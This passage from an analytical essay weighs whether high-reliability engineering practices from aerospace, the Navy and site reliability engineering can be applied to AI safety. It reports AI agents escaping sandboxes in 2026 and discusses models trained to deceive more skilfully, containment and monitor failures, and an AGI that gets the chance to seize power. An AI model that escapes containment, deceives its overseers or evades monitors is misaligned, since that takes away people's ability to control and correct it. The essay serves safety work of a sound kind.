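Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which makes it loosely coupled. The high reliability researchers wrote that people in high reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". NASA did not know the Shuttle that well, and after two decades its engineers still did not fully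 understand why foam came off the tank.

They object that Perrow treats backups as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. They can even limit the harm from an accident without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

The MIT team also insists that reliability and safety are different. Investigators attributed the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to a false signal generated when its legs unfolded. The software registered the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending, even though the legs and the software both worked as their designers had specified.

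The MIT paper recommends Leveson's own method, so it is not a neutral comparison, but its criticism of both theories seems right. It also gives a developer a practical way to choose between safeguards. Suppose agents in a cyber evaluation can reach a shared internal service. A second monitor would give another program access to that service, and each monitoring team may relax because it trusts the other. Removing the connection simplifies the system and eliminates that escape route. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in accepting added controls if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. An AI developer can do this for its networks and staff, but nobody can yet simplify the inside of a large trained model in the same way.

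### Byrnes's argument that AI lacks what reliable engineering needs

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that ordinary engineering practice does not fit artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. Byrnes was formerly a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He says he is familiar with their methods but not an expert.

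He says reliable engineering starts with a specification. His colleagues knew what their sensor had to measure, how often and how accurately. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that runs a company, because much of its value would come from ideas its owners had not thought of. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, he could not have worked from a specification for cloud computing, since that business did not yet exist.

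Engineers also need to know the environment a system will operate in. They can list the temperatures, vibrations and radiation that a spacecraft will be exposed to and reproduce many of them in a laboratory. An AGI would work in a world that other AGIs were changing, and its developer could not safely test it with the freedom and power it would later have.

The third requirement is a model that predicts performance from the properties of the parts. Engineers run tests partly to compare the measurements with its predictions, since a mismatch can reveal a danger they had not thought of. AI developers can measure how often an AI model misbehaves in a test, but they have no comparable theory to explain the result and predict what the AI model will do elsewhere.

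Byrnes questions whether developers can learn by trial and error as AI gradually improves. He draws an analogy to the old fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

The solar probe had to work on its first visit to the Sun, and he thinks AGI will likewise have to behave well the first time it gets the chance to seize power. Despite his more dismissive premises, he regards aerospace engineering practices as the bare minimum for such a task, and he criticises AI companies for racing towards it without them.

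### Achiam's view and the case for forbidden states

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam, whom he identifies as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had made. In 2022 he urged AI researchers to write a proper specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out behaviours and acceptable error rates for each use.

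A commenter on the essay offered a more modest version. Following Leveson's methods, engineers could specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states that make those outcomes possible. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, they treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent and do not have to describe everything else the device might do.

Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He argues that a clever AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes. If it follows the spirit, the list could just say "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will obey that either.

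His reply holds for rules that the AI itself must obey, but it is weaker for states that people and equipment around the AI can prevent. Without knowing what the agent is thinking, staff can check for forbidden states such as an agent running without a monitor or a test environment with a route to the internet. In another response to Byrnes, Troynikov similarly suggests limiting measurable resources such as computing power and electricity.

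These controls work only while they are stronger than the system they contain. OpenAI's agents found ways out of its sandboxes in 2026, so a claim that a state is impossible needs testing against each new model. Some dangerous states also have no clear boundary. For example, an agent authorised to send e-mail could deceive someone without breaking a technical limit.

A defined scope helps for the same reason. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for confidence that a system will avoid unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". A developer can define the scope of one training run fairly precisely, but not the scope of an agent with broad permission to pursue a business goal, which is the case that worries Byrnes.

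### The argument that AI is not an exception

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI's novelty does not rule out older safety methods. They point out that large software systems have always been complex, constantly changing and prone to surprises, yet some technology companies keep theirs running very reliably.

They credit *site reliability engineering*, a discipline Google developed. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, which is called its error budget. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Once a team has used up the budget, it delays new features, and an executive who overrides this has to accept a formal review afterwards. Engineers therefore do not have to win the argument for reliability again each time a product manager wants to launch.

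This precedent supports pre-agreed limits, but an outage is unusually hard to ignore because customers notice it at once and the company loses money. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), which a former ExxonMobil engineer wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes such *evident failures* from *hidden failures*. A driver notices a flat tyre immediately but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

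The same essay argues that applying other industries' standards to AI could mean stopping its development. It estimates that the highest risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is about a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing one death. Mature industries do not start an operation unless they can show that it meets the required standard. For evidence, they usually have decades of data and detailed causal models, while AI developers have benchmarks. The essay therefore favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

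Kroll and colleagues would not frame the problem this way, because they set aside risks from hypothetical future AI. Much of their apparent disagreement with Byrnes comes from this difference in subject. The evidence from the 2026 incidents favours Kroll and colleagues, because an unchecked internet connection and a warning that never reached the right people are familiar failures with known remedies. Byrnes's argument becomes stronger as models get better at defeating containment, since the remedies then depend on predicting how the model will behave.

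An imperfect comparison can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI is intangible, develops faster and belongs mainly to private companies. Hatz answers that a comparison can supply concepts and warnings even when nobody should copy the institutions. The Challenger disaster is one such warning, because managers made engineers prove that the launch would fail, and managers of any technology can make the same mistake.

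### Why safety culture may be hard to build at AI companies

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, argues that audits and standards turn into box-ticking unless people care about safety, and that AI companies have particular trouble creating a safety culture. People in the field disagree about what the risks are. The worst risks are rare, lie in the future and would mostly harm people outside the company, whereas a pilot shares the danger with the passengers. Safety cultures usually grow around routines such as checklists and drills, which suit present dangers better than future ones. AI companies also inherit habits from universities, where few researchers worry about harm from their work, and from start-ups, which praise speed. These habits are hard to change once a company is large.

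The events of 2026 have weakened one of these reasons, because an agent that escapes its sandbox is now a present danger and staff can practise responding to it every month. The problem of who bears the risk remains, since an engineer who skips an isolation check is unlikely to be the person whose computer gets attacked.

Copying too much is also risky. A commenter on the LessWrong post *high reliability orgs and ai companies* predicts that if companies import expensive practices that don't fit, they will come to treat breaking them as normal. The commenter argues that checklists suit aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well, which isn't true of most AI research. The commenter makes an exception for a culture of reporting problems without fear. The commenter's prediction is a good reason to start with a few rules that staff can follow every time, since people who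 learn to ignore one pointless form may also ignore a useful one.

### Release cycles of weeks

Airliners stay in service for decades, so a manufacturer can spread years of safety work over that time. But an AI developer may replace a model within weeks. If a full review takes longer than the gap between releases, managers will either delay the product or approve it based on old evidence.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes building the evidence continuously as a system changes, without reducing rigour to save time. It says each step of the argument should follow logically from the evidence, and whoever makes the argument should have to address explicit counterclaims.

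A developer could save review time by separating claims about the model from claims about its surroundings, such as containment and staffing. Suppose a safety case has 40 claims and each takes two staff-days to check, so a full review takes 80 staff-days. If 30 of the claims concern surroundings that have not changed, reviewers can concentrate on the other ten and finish in 20 staff-days. But they still have to check whether a new model makes an old claim false, since a model that is better at hacking can make an unchanged sandbox unsafe.

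### Competitors who may not stop

High reliability researchers observed their aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Dulac and colleagues point out that a carrier at war has other priorities. Even under SUBSAFE, Cold War pressure led the Navy to cut safety-critical work from the submarine Scorpion's overhaul before its loss in 1968, according to Kroll and colleagues. AI executives who believe they are in a race may think more like wartime commanders.

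Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The risk is especially high when competitors are closely matched. An AI developer could increase risk in a similar way by giving its agents more access because its monitor has improved.

Competition is a much stronger argument against safeguards that cause long delays than against those that don't. A company that paused for six months could lose its lead, but it takes only hours to name the person who accepts a risk, record a waiver or let a worried employee speak to an assessor.

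### AI systems that do the work to be checked

In aerospace, people write the procedures and do most of the checking. AI developers increasingly use AI to write code, test defences and read logs. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack also relied on AI.

A telecommunications engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wants one AI system to produce code and another to produce the guardrails that check it, for the same reason that developers should not test their own work. This is sensible, but the two systems may be less independent than they seem. Models that learned from similar data can miss the same faults, so a developer should plant some and test whether both models miss the same ones.

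Another commenter on Byrnes's essay hopes that if 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre are well behaved, they could police the rest, as institutions do with unreliable people. That depends on the systems failing independently. If they are copies of one model, a message that misleads one may mislead them all, much as the same maintenance mistake disabled all three engines on the Eastern L-1011.

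Adding a human approver may not solve this. Suppose agents propose 500 changes a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking every change would take almost 42 hours of work a day, more than five full-time reviewers could do. A single approver would have to sign most changes unread. Kroll and colleagues warn that people who act as a backup for automation become complacent and then take the blame when it fails. A developer should therefore limit the number of changes to what its reviewers can check, or restrict what unchecked changes can affect.

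### Which mechanisms need a predictive model

Byrnes's third requirement helps sort aerospace safeguards by how easily an AI developer could use them. Some need a model that predicts what the AI will do, while others mainly need a person with clear authority and access to the facts.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Technical authority and waivers | Clear authority; a predictive model to justify some limits | A named person can refuse an exception even if the original limit was a rough judgement |
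| Hazard analysis | A model of the people, tools and networks around the AI | It can find an unsafe connection without predicting the AI's choices |
| Safety case for containment | A model of the containment, with tests against each new AI | Records can show isolation, but a stronger AI may break it |
| Safety case for the AI's behaviour | A predictive model | It makes claims about situations that nobody has tested |
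| Readiness review | Clear authority | People can report unfinished work and disagreement |
| Stop authority | Clear authority | Doubt is enough to justify a pause |
| Automatic cut-off | A measurable limit | Equipment can enforce a limit on time, access or computing power |
| Safety management system | Clear authority and feedback | An executive can act on alerts and failed controls |
| Internal audit | Clear authority and access to records | Auditors can check whether staff use a control |
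| Certification that a model is safe | A predictive model | The certificate covers future use |
| Embedded evaluation | Access; a predictive model for broad assurance | One counterexample can refute a claim, but clean tests cannot prove it |
| Incident reporting and investigation | Clear authority and legal protection | Both start from something that has already happened |
| Protection for dissent | Clear authority | A board can block retaliation whether or not the warning is correct |
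| Backup safeguards | Knowledge of how failures are related | Two barriers help little if the same fault disables both |

Most of the mechanisms that need only authority can stop or delay work, or reveal a problem. Those that need a predictive model are mainly the ones that declare a system safe. On the aircraft carriers, a junior sailor could abort a landing but could not order one. Stopping requires less knowledge because the fallback is usually familiar, such as flying another approach or keeping a training run paused.

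However, a safety office with authority can still judge badly. Without its own tests, it would either approve whatever the research team proposed or refuse so often that the chief executive stopped listening.
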